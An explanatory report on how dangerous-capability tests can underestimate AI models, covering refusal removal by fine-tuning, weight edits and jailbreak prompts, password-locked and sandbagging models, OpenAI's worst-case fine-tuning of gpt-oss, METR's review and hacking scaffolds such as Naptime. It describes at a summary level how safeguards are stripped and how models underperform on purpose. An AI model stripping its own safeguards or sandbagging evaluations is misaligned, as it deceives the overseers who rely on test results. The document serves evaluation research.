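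Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied accuracy by compliance and called the result "effective dangerous capabilities". For the largest Llama model, this was 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03, before the extra training and 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, after it. Accuracy didn't change, so the whole increase came from compliance. The highest scores were slightly above 0.8, in models whose accuracy was almost as high and which refused almost nothing.

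| Model | Biology accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Product, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.01, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0.00, 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.15, 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.03, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67%, 67% | 75%, 79% | 0.50, 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84%, 84% | 21%, 92% | 0.18, 0.77 |

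The table gives results for the extra training, the only method the researchers managed to apply to all eleven models. They concluded that the gap between a model's scores with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. That is only roughly true of the Llama models. The score without safeguards rose steadily with size, but the gap was smaller for Llama 3.3 70B (0.49) than for the 8B model (0.53), because the 70B model refused less with its safeguards in place.

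The scoring method for knowledge also guaranteed part of the result. Refusals could not lower accuracy, so making the model more willing to answer could not raise it. The extra training could still have damaged the model's knowledge or brought out knowledge that safety training had suppressed, but it did little of either. Safety training seems to have changed what these models would say without changing what they knew about biology.

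### Is multiplying justified?

The chance that a model answers a question and gets it right is

P(answers and is right) = P(answers) × P(is right, given that it answers)

This is always true if both terms on the right refer to the same questions, but the Safety Gap study used different ones. It measured compliance on openly harmful questions that required a written answer, and accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions with four options. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

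Guessing also makes the product too high. A model that guessed on every multiple-choice question would get a quarter of them right and score 0.25. The usual correction for guessing lowers the largest Llama model's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.80 and its product from 0.68 to 0.64. It lowers the smallest Llama model's product from 0.33 to about 0.25.

A more serious problem is that choosing an answer is easier than writing one. The same four researchers had compared the two a few months earlier in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025). They rewrote WMDP chemistry questions as realistic requests for help, without answer options, and kept the 39 that a safety filter marked as unsafe. Llama 3.1 70B got 64 percent of the original multiple-choice questions right. Removing its refusals reduced the share of the 39 questions it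 refused from 46 percent to 8 percent, but the share it answered correctly stayed at 15 percent. Multiplying the multiple-choice score by the share of questions not refused would have predicted a rise from about 35 percent to 59 percent.

Bowen and colleagues altered five models, and only one gave more correct written answers afterwards. Its score rose from 15 to 23 percent, a difference of three questions. The researchers doubted these figures. Their automated grader recorded one model as refusing 84 percent of the questions and answering 18 percent correctly, which is impossible because the two add up to more than 100 percent. They trusted the multiple-choice scores more. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to read 0.68 as a 68 percent chance of getting a correct answer to a dangerous question.

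OpenAI has measured the combination directly for some of its closed models by grading written answers to the same sensitive biology questions with and without refusals. In its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reported that the released model scored 0 percent on questions about every stage of making a biological threat because it refused. A version without safeguards scored from 0 to 59 percent depending on the stage, with an average of about 26 percent. That version scored 83 percent on the WMDP biology questions, so if it answered everything, Dombrowski and colleagues' formula would give it about 0.83, roughly three times its average score on the written questions.

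The product is still useful for comparing a model with and without its refusals. In both the GPT-4.5 results and the Safety Gap study, the score rose from near zero to a substantial level when refusals were removed. But the product exaggerates how much correct help the altered model would give, so anyone setting a danger threshold on this scale would have to allow for that.

### Which questions refusals affect

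Suppose a model would get a fraction *a* of a test's questions right if it answered them all, but it refuses a fraction *r*, and the testers mark each refusal as wrong. If the refusals are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, the reported score is

a × (1 − r)

and refusals have hidden *a* × *r*. They hide the most when a capable model refuses nearly everything, and nothing when the model does not recognise the questions as harmful. OpenAI's comparisons for GPT-4.5, and those in OpenAI's *deep research system card* for a system that searches the web and writes reports, include both extremes.

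| System | Questions | With refusals | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Sensitive questions about biological threats, written answers | 0% | 0–59%, by stage |
| GPT-4.5 | Faults in ordinary laboratory protocols, written answers | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-4.5 | WMDP biology, multiple choice | 85% | 83% |
| Deep research | Sensitive questions about biological threats, written answers | 0% | Over 20% in each category |
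| Deep research | Problems in virology experiments, multiple choice | 55% | 62% |
| Deep research | WMDP biology, multiple choice | 90% | 90% |

Refusals did not lower the score on the laboratory protocols, even though that test required written answers. The effect of refusals depended on whether the question sounded harmful. The virology questions are a middle case because they deal with practical work on viruses, which has both medical and harmful uses. On these questions, the version of deep research without safeguards scored 7 points higher, but OpenAI did not say how much of that difference was due to refusals.

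Proxy questions have become less reliable in this respect as developers have trained models to be more cautious about biology. In April 2026 SecureBio compared an unreleased version of GPT-5.5 with other recent models on a test of laboratory work with especially dangerous viruses. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, GPT-5.4 could score at most 65 percent, whatever its ability.

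SecureBio corrected for this by also scoring the models on only the questions they answered. This is fairer, but it leaves less than a tenth of the test for Opus 4, and the questions a model answers may be easier than the rest. Refusals can also be incomplete. In one task, the GPT-5.5 version refused in every run, but sometimes went on to give an "alternative" that met many of the original task's requirements. A grader who counted every reply as a refusal would have missed this help.

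### What this means for the early tests

Refusals had the least effect on the multiple-choice tests. Google tested safety-trained versions of Gemma 2 on such questions, but the results for Llama, Qwen and GPT-4.5 suggest that removing the refusals would hardly have changed Gemma's scores. If Google underestimated Gemma 2 on these questions, refusals were probably not the reason.

Models also showed a lot of knowledge when answering harmless questions, without any attempt to remove their safeguards. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), published results for five unnamed models from major developers. It asked them more than 600 unpublished questions about biology and chemistry, worded like requests for help with scientific work. Most of the models did about as well as human experts, who had web access and up to an hour for each question. Refusals therefore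 cannot be the main reason studies of human participants found so little benefit, unless models refused the participants' own questions far more often.

Refusals hid capabilities in the Llama 2 experiment by Gopal and colleagues, where participants made openly murderous requests that were equivalent to openly harmful test questions.

Participants in the other studies could reword a question or look up the answer online, so a refusal slowed them down but did not necessarily keep them from the answer. The formula above therefore does not apply to these studies. In the RAND study, for example, participants using the model that refused less did not produce better plans, and the experts in OpenAI's GPT-4 study met no refusals.

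A study can measure the effect of refusals by including both a model that refuses and one that doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* system card describes an experiment later in 2024 in which experts and novices worked with the internet, with ordinary GPT-4o or with a version trained to answer risky biology questions. The difference between the two GPT-4o groups shows how much refusals hindered people, and the difference between the internet group and the group with the specially trained version shows how much the model could help without refusals. As far as the public record shows, nobody ran an equivalent experiment with an open-weight model in 2023 or 2024.

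Refusals may matter most in Meta's chemical and biological study of Llama 3, because Meta did not state which version its teams used. Refusals hid nothing if the teams had a helpful-only version. But if they used the chat version, the two model sizes should have behaved very differently. In the Safety Gap study, the unaltered Llama 3.1 70B answered 39 percent of the harmful biology questions and the 405B model only 3 percent. A team that asked the larger model direct questions about a weapon would have received almost no help until it found a way around the refusals.

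Refusals probably explain less of Meta's hacking results. Its phishing test used helpful-only models, and in its autonomous hacking test the models attempted the attacks but failed, which suggests they lacked skill more than willingness.

A later comparison of hacking agents also gives little evidence that removing refusals reliably improves them. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested four open-weight models and altered versions of each on the same 30 tasks, such as finding a planted security flaw in software. Each model ran each task five times. One of Google's Gemma 4 models succeeded in 0.7 percent of runs as released and 14.0 percent when altered, and another went from 0 to 10.7 percent. But Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 5.3 to 2.0 percent when altered, and the altered Llama 3.1 8B could not use the tools correctly.

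Even Gemma's improvement was not clearly due to fewer refusals. David and Gervais recorded no refusals from the larger Gemma model, and the altered Gemma models were also better at ordinary programming tasks. Other people had made the altered versions and may have changed more than the models' willingness to comply. David and Gervais concluded that the refusal rate alone does not explain how well an agent performs.

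### The cost and side effects of removing refusals

Removing refusals from the 2024 models took little data or computing. Dombrowski and colleagues used a few dozen examples and no more than 24 training steps for any model, and a single server with eight high-end processors was enough even for the 405B model. The direct edit to the weights required no training. Both methods need only a tiny fraction of the resources used to develop such a model, and are well within reach of what Tse and colleagues call a skilled developer.

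Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, including many explicit refusals, its compliance with harmful biology requests rose from 0 to 86 percent. The 405B model's compliance rose from 3 to 77 percent. Someone who adapts a model for an innocent purpose and publishes it may therefore give others a version that refuses much less.

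But the extra training made the models' answers worse. The researchers asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model rate the replies. After training on harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 93 to 70 percent, while the 405B model fell only from 97 to 92. The multiple-choice scores showed no such loss. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work, explains that quality was rated separately from truthfulness, so the models may have written worse answers without knowing less.

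The direct edit did much less damage. It left Llama 3.1 8B at 92 percent and raised its compliance to 98 percent, compared with 73 percent after the extra training. A tester who tried only the extra training would have underestimated both how often the model could be made to comply and how well it could then write. However, the edit failed on the smallest Qwen model, and the researchers could not make a good edited version of the 405B Llama.

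Prompts can also get past refusals without making the answers much less accurate. In its 2024 tests, AISI used simple attacks that worked through the ordinary public interface. Every model it attacked answered almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. To check accuracy, AISI applied the attacks to harmless questions on similar subjects and saw no substantial drop in correct answers. Like Dombrowski and colleagues, it had to assume the same was true of the harmful questions.

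Testing only a developer's own helpful-only version can also underestimate a model. On a set of practical programming tasks, GPT-4.5 scored 40 percent as released and only 25 percent in the version without safeguards. Refusals can't explain why the released version scored higher. It may have had more training of other kinds, or OpenAI may have tested the two under slightly different conditions. Testers should therefore check that the helpful-only version does ordinary tasks as well as the released one.

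### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report test results for a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards estimates what someone could do after getting around them, and testing with safeguards shows how well they work. Their example compares two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both answered between 70 and 75 percent of the WMDP chemistry questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with about half of the 39 dangerous requests, while o1 complied with no more than 15 percent. If the danger threshold were 60 percent on the chemistry questions, o1 might still be safe to offer through a company's own website, but GPT-4o would not. If OpenAI published the weights, this difference would hardly matter, because users could remove the refusals from either model.

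Bowen and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they suggest that two other models might be safe even with open weights if the threshold were 60 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 55 percent and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45. But the researchers tested only the released versions, using harmless questions, and did not train them in chemistry. As they say elsewhere in the paper, such a score is a lower bound on what a model can do.

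An early 2025 review of companies' published reports found that few companies reported both kinds of result. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions without saying how often these refused, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Government and independent testers also worked mostly with released models, often because they had no access to anything else.

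Bowen and colleagues criticised Meta for offering only one vague sentence about chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1, but they overlooked the longer description in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. They also noticed that some of the models Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused requests, which is further evidence that "without guardrails" did not mean helpful-only.

Bowen and colleagues discuss the objection that a developer needs only one good argument that a model is safe. If a version without safeguards can't do anything dangerous, the developer has no need to show that the released version refuses. They reply that testing refusals now shows whether the same methods will protect later, more capable models. That is a good reason to do the research, but judging the current model doesn't require testing its refusals. For an open-weight release, the test without safeguards matters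 more, because a good result can support the decision to publish, while a high refusal rate is little evidence of what people will do with the weights.

Another objection is that a helpful-only version is dangerous because someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues answer that companies can restrict access and improve their security. The objection is weaker for a model whose weights the company is about to publish, since outsiders will soon be able to make a similar version.

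OpenAI took this approach when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports how helpful-only versions scored on sensitive biology questions, which the released model would have refused, scoring zero. OpenAI tested the rival open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 with jailbreak prompts instead of retraining them, and without the web search that gpt-oss had.

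## How much can further training add?

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to its existing knowledge. Further training can also add skill, but few early testers tried it. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made the most thorough published attempt to measure this effect at release by training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could. Its biology scores rose mostly because it stopped refusing and could search the web. Training on biology added a few points at most, and training on hacking added so little that the difference could have been due to chance. These results come from one model, which OpenAI had already trained heavily before release.

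### Recovering a hidden ability

If extra training fails to raise a model's score, testers can't easily tell whether the training was poor or the model lacked the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities themselves. They trained language models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to restore the ability without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the ability each method recovered.

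The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights and covered four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions and explaining mistakes in code. The researchers tried two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself, and the training makes whatever led to a right answer more likely.

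Supervised fine-tuning worked very well when the examples were good. On tasks with long answers, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model can learn little from a one-letter answer. Training on examples from one subject also recovered ability in others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each.

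Poor examples worked much less well. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden ability, even with more examples. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens an early safety test in which Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by training it on answers from an earlier version of Claude. A low score on that test might have reflected the quality of those answers.

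Reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognise a right answer, not worked examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did badly in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that the training rarely had a correct solution to reward.

These failures matter more in biology than in hacking because few people can write expert examples of a laboratory plan, and checking a plan takes longer than checking the answer to a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise. Gopal and colleagues spent $20 training Llama 2 only on more virology papers, without worked examples or rewards, which is another reason not to read much into the training's lack of effect.

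A password may also be easier to undo than what hides an ability in an ordinary model. In a toy task with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though still few. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models made to underperform on purpose, also found training effective and gave the same warning about passwords.

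Researchers have since looked for ways to recover hidden abilities without retraining. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested one such method on eleven password-locked models, with fine-tuning as the benchmark. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still described supervised fine-tuning as a strong method and the most widely used.

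All this work concerns abilities a model already has. An attacker might also want to teach a model something new, which is harder and more expensive. OpenAI's study covered both.

### OpenAI's simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars ("7 figures"). Such an attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This sets the budget B in the elicitation gap at a few million dollars, though realistic attackers might not spend that much. OpenAI also used the software it uses to train its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match.

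Altering a model is closer to building one than this description suggests. OpenAI reports that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, which is within a seven-figure budget. The imagined attacker mainly lacks the expertise, the data and the money for failed attempts.

The researchers worked with the larger model, in a version close to the one OpenAI released. They first trained it to stop refusing. They then made two specialised versions:

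- The biology version learned to use a web browser while working through biology questions, some of them public and some written privately with experts. Early trials showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, so the researchers also created practice material for that skill.
- The hacking version practised on 264 CTF challenges, with a command line, standard security tools and a web browser. The researchers blocked every site they could find that contained solutions.

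They compared the results with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger level in both biology and hacking. If gpt-oss was still weaker than o3 after this training, it was presumably below "High" too.

### Gains in biology

The table shows how much each step added on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The scores are approximate percentages from Wallace and colleagues' charts. Each score column after the first includes the steps before it.

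| Test | As released | Refusals removed | Web browsing added | Biology training added | Best rival open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | 0 | 63 | 67 | 72 | 77 (Qwen 3) |
| Little-known practical knowledge, multiple choice | 68 | 67 | 75 | 76 | 75 (Kimi K2) |
| Faults in published protocols | 27 | 23 | 26 | 28 | 24 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 18 (DeepSeek R1) |

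On the written questions, removing refusals accounted for 63 points of the 72-point gain. On the multiple-choice test, the model hardly ever refused, and nearly all of the 8-point gain came from web browsing. Specialised biology training added about 5 points on the written questions and less than 3 on each of the other tests. Wallace and colleagues likewise attributed most of the improvement to ending refusals and adding the browser.

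The order of the steps affects these figures. Browsing could not have improved the model's results on the written questions while it was still refusing them, and biology training might have added more for a model that could not look things up. But the order in the table is realistic, because an attacker would take the cheap steps first. Removing refusals costs little, as the experiments on Llama and Qwen showed, and anyone can connect a model to a search engine. It seems that an attacker could have closed most of this model's biology gap for a small fraction of the assumed budget.

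Training helped least with laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had aimed some of it at that skill. On the test with published protocols, the model's score rose by less than 2 points in total, or about two more correct answers out of 108. The median human expert scored 42 percent on this test, compared with 28 percent for the trained model. On the unpublished protocols, an expert who did better than 80 percent of the expert group scored 36 percent, compared with the model's 26.

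The written questions gave the opposite result. Human experts scored only about 20 percent on them, so the model outscored them as soon as it stopped refusing. On the protocol tests, the released version already scored close to the best that OpenAI could obtain. Testers who had used only the released model would have been wrong about its ability on the written questions but roughly right about the protocol tests.

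The researchers also tried asking the model the same multiple-choice question many times and taking the most common answer. This made no difference.

On four more tests run by SecureBio, the trained versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. On OpenAI's own four tests, the trained model beat o3 only on the multiple-choice questions, by one point. These results support OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3, though the margin was narrow on some tests.

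### Gains in hacking

The hacking version scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level CTFs, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the hacking version finished 3 percentage points behind o3. The researchers could not compare the two versions on the easier challenges because the hacking version had trained on them.

They also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a series of steps to reach a goal. No model completed any of them without help. (The paper implies that some models succeeded when they received hints, but the model card reports that none did.)

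Neither of the steps that had helped most in biology helped with the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent.

Most of the failures had little to do with computer security. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that hacking practice did little to correct these problems, since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks. A model with less of that training before release might have gained more from the practice.

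The researchers then trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by an early version of o3, using the original attempts in one experiment and gpt-oss's own rewording of them in another. In a third experiment, the model proposed several possible next steps at each point and chose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss level with o3.

In the password experiments, a few good examples could quickly recover a hidden ability, but training gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts produced no improvement. This suggests that gpt-oss scored low because it lacked the necessary skill, not because nobody had found the right way to bring the skill out.

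Persistence might achieve more than training. An attacker can let a model try again until it succeeds, so the researchers estimated how the chance of success would grow with the number of attempts, k, using the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but with a smaller α the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and each further attempt adds less. For example, if α is 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only the square root of 367, or about 19, independent ones.

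By fitting this curve to their scores and extrapolating, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75 percent on the professional CTFs. They called the method naive. The formula also treats all the challenges as equally hard. If more than a quarter of them were beyond the model, no number of attempts would reach 75 percent.

Someone using their own computers to search publicly available software for flaws may be able to make a few hundred attempts, and failed attempts do no harm. Someone breaking into a live network, however, risks discovery with each failure. The same score can therefore mean different levels of danger for different kinds of attack, as Wallace and colleagues also noted.

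### What OpenAI did not try

The study assumed an attacker with ample money and software, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training datasets were fairly small and left out important skills. For example, the hacking exercises included plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, was also simple, although earlier research had found that more elaborate ones could help. For this reason, the model card describes the hacking scores as lower bounds.

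The researchers did not try more pre-training either. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and roughly halved some other biology material, which an attacker could try to restore through further pre-training. To estimate how much that might help, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After both models were given the same training to stop them refusing requests, o4-mini had no clear advantage in biology. This suggests that restoring the data would not have brought easy gains, but the two models differed in other ways, and the researchers still said that extra pre-training might have raised the scores.

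Some of the errors may instead overstate how much further training adds. The researchers trained gpt-oss on material resembling the tests, which can raise a score more than it raises useful ability. They also assembled data that, as they noted, a novice probably couldn't have collected.

The study does not estimate the gap at smaller budgets. Outside reviewers had asked for clearer assumptions about attackers with few resources, and OpenAI clarified them but left cost estimates for later. The results show roughly what a very capable attacker could do with this model in 2025, but give only indirect evidence about what someone could do with $1,000 or $50,000.

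### The untrained rivals

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open-weight models as a group more dangerous in biology. It concluded that the effect would not be significant, because another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests. But the other open models had received no extra training and, on OpenAI's own tests, had no web browser. To estimate roughly what a browser might add, the researchers tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

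Wallace and colleagues stated that they were underestimating the worst these rivals could do. For the decision about gpt-oss, this error was on the cautious side, because if the rivals were stronger than they appeared, gpt-oss added even less to what attackers could already download.

The same omission is more worrying for the wider question of whether tests underestimate open models. On the written questions, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 scored about 77 and 74 percent with neither a browser nor extra training, compared with 72 percent for gpt-oss with both, although the differences were within the margin of error. Browsing and biology training together had added about 9 points to gpt-oss's score on this test. If they had added as much to Qwen 3's, it would have scored well above both gpt-oss and o3, but nobody in the study tried this. The most dangerous open model available in August 2025 may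 therefore have been one that OpenAI tested only lightly.

The comparison also depended on timing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so OpenAI relied on its own tests of the two newer models to conclude that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. The marginal risk of releasing a model can therefore change within weeks as other models come out.

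These rankings date from August 2025, and even then o3 was not OpenAI's most capable model in biology. In July the company had started treating another closed system, ChatGPT agent, as "High" in that area. By December 2026, newer models had overtaken every model in the comparison. OpenAI had moved on to its GPT-6 series and Moonshot to Kimi K3, and leading closed models could break into much harder simulated networks without help. The study's method and its separation of the sources of gain are still useful, but its statement that existing models were well below "High" in hacking is out of date.

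### METR's review

OpenAI asked for outside reviews of its methods from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and the evaluation group METR. The reviewers saw an early draft, a description of the training data and records from a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI then ran its experiments on gpt-oss with their comments in mind.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its account, OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, while METR's own table counts eight. It considered five of the six urgent ones fully implemented:

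- checking the test that used published protocols, an earlier version of which had given scores that were too high
- training the model on material more like that test
- showing how scores changed with more computing or more attempts
- stating what resources the imagined attacker had
- separating failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability

These changes were substantial. The first mattered because the protocol test had an unusually large influence on the verdict. According to METR, o3 was close to OpenAI's "High" threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test on published protocols, so a model that also did well on that test might have crossed the threshold.

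OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. It declined to use stronger scaffolding on every test because it expected little benefit from repeating them all. It also rejected a suggestion to stop using the published-protocol test when deciding whether a model was "High". One reviewer had argued that the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that it measured something the other tests missed.

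METR considered its sixth urgent recommendation only partly met. It had asked OpenAI to publish and justify clear criteria for calling a model "High", such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

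The objection is serious because the choice of expert score can change the result. On the multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, the trained gpt-oss scored about 76 percent. A strong individual expert scored 63 percent, while the experts' most common answers scored 80 percent. The model therefore beat the experts on two of OpenAI's four tests when compared with a strong individual, but on only one when compared with the most common answers. Neither count shows that gpt-oss was "High", and its weak results on protocols are a good reason to think it was not. But outsiders can't check how close it came without knowing the threshold.

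METR's independence was limited. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to the unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which probably excluded anything as slow as more pre-training. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

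OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider what would happen if someone with greater resources improved the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

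## How much do tools and agent scaffolds add?

On easy hacking exercises, better scaffolds have added far more than fine-tuning added to gpt-oss. In June 2024, researchers at Google raised one set of scores from 5 to 100 percent by giving a model tools and repeated attempts. In 2025, a Princeton-led team used less than $36 of computing to improve a 2024 open-weight model's score by more than 40 percent. But most of that gain came from letting the model try again, and earlier open models usually failed even with a scaffold that worked for GPT-4.

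### What a scaffold changes

A scaffold runs a model in a loop so it can act, read the result and try again. Its designer chooses which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can see, how many turns it gets, whether it must write a plan first, and how often it may start over.

Extra turns alone can make a large difference. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) tested the same models with one turn and with up to ten on ordinary programming tasks. On 1,034 database questions, GPT-4's score rose from 9 to 74 percent because it could look through the tables and correct its mistakes. Two open-weight models gained much less. Vicuna-13B rose from 3 to 6 percent and StarChat-16B from 9 to 10. The contrast was weaker on 200 command-line tasks, where GPT-4 gained about 15 points and Vicuna about 9. Some of the gain came from automatic marking, which ended the task as soon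 as the model gave a correct answer.

A scaffold can also lower a score. ReAct, a method in which the model writes down its reasoning before each action, raised GPT-3.5's score on the database questions from 47 to 59 percent but cut its score on the command-line tasks from 47 to 21 percent. With ReAct the model had to decide when it had finished, which may explain some of the drop. A tester who tries only one scaffold can't tell whether it suits the task.

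To estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, testers usually run a task more than k times and work out how often a random selection of k runs would include a success. If c of n runs succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For a model that succeeds in 3 of 12 runs, pass@1 is 25 percent and pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 84 percent.

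Repeated attempts only help with tasks the model can sometimes solve. If a model solves half the tasks 50 percent of the time and never solves the rest, its pass@1 (the share of tasks it solves in one attempt) is 25 percent, and more attempts can't raise the share it solves above 50 percent.

### Project Naptime

Meta's early hacking tests left out nearly all such tools and scaffolds. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a security flaw, and asked models for an input that would exploit it. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Code Llama and others, and concluded that models needed further work to become good at this task.

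Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the format made the tasks unrealistically hard. The model received a whole program and had to answer without writing out any reasoning or running the program.

Glazunov and Brand reran two groups of these tasks with Naptime, a scaffold they designed to imitate how a human researcher works. The model could browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. When the model reported success, the system automatically checked the result. The model had up to 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each.

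In the headline results, scores rose from 5 to 100 percent on "buffer overflow" tasks and from 24 to 76 percent on "advanced memory corruption" tasks, both of which involve programs that mishandle the computer's memory. The first comparison uses two GPT-4 Turbo scores, but the second seems to compare different models, because 24 percent was the previous top score and GPT-4 Turbo had scored only 16 percent in Meta's test.

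Glazunov and Brand also found that some of the memory corruption tasks had a much easier, unintended solution. The table gives the scores after they removed it.

| Task and model | Plain prompt, 1 attempt | Plain prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
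| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27% | 32% | 22% | 58% |
| Memory corruption, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% | 32% | 19% | 39% |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14% | 20% | 28% | 47% |

Nearly all of the two stronger models' success on the buffer overflow tasks came from tools. GPT-4 Turbo scored 71 percent in a single attempt with Naptime's tools, but it produced only partial solutions in twenty attempts without them.

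The gains on the memory corruption tests were smaller. Part of the improvement over Meta's scores came from better measurement, because Glazunov and Brand added software that detects crashes more reliably. In the corrected tests, this alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 12 to 26 percent. Tools and repeated attempts helped more together than either did alone. Naptime added a further 6 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score in one attempt but 23 points over twenty. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with Naptime in one attempt but much higher over twenty.

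Glazunov and Brand had not found the limit either. When they doubled the number of steps to 32, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the uncorrected memory corruption tasks rose from 60 to 76 percent.

They believed that smaller models struggled because Naptime requires a model to chain many tool calls together without a mistake. The prompt also contributed, because it did not say that the buffer overflow tasks required exploiting a flaw. Adding a sentence that said so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 26 percent to as much as 72 percent. An evaluator who had stopped at the first result would have concluded that the model was too weak to use the scaffold.

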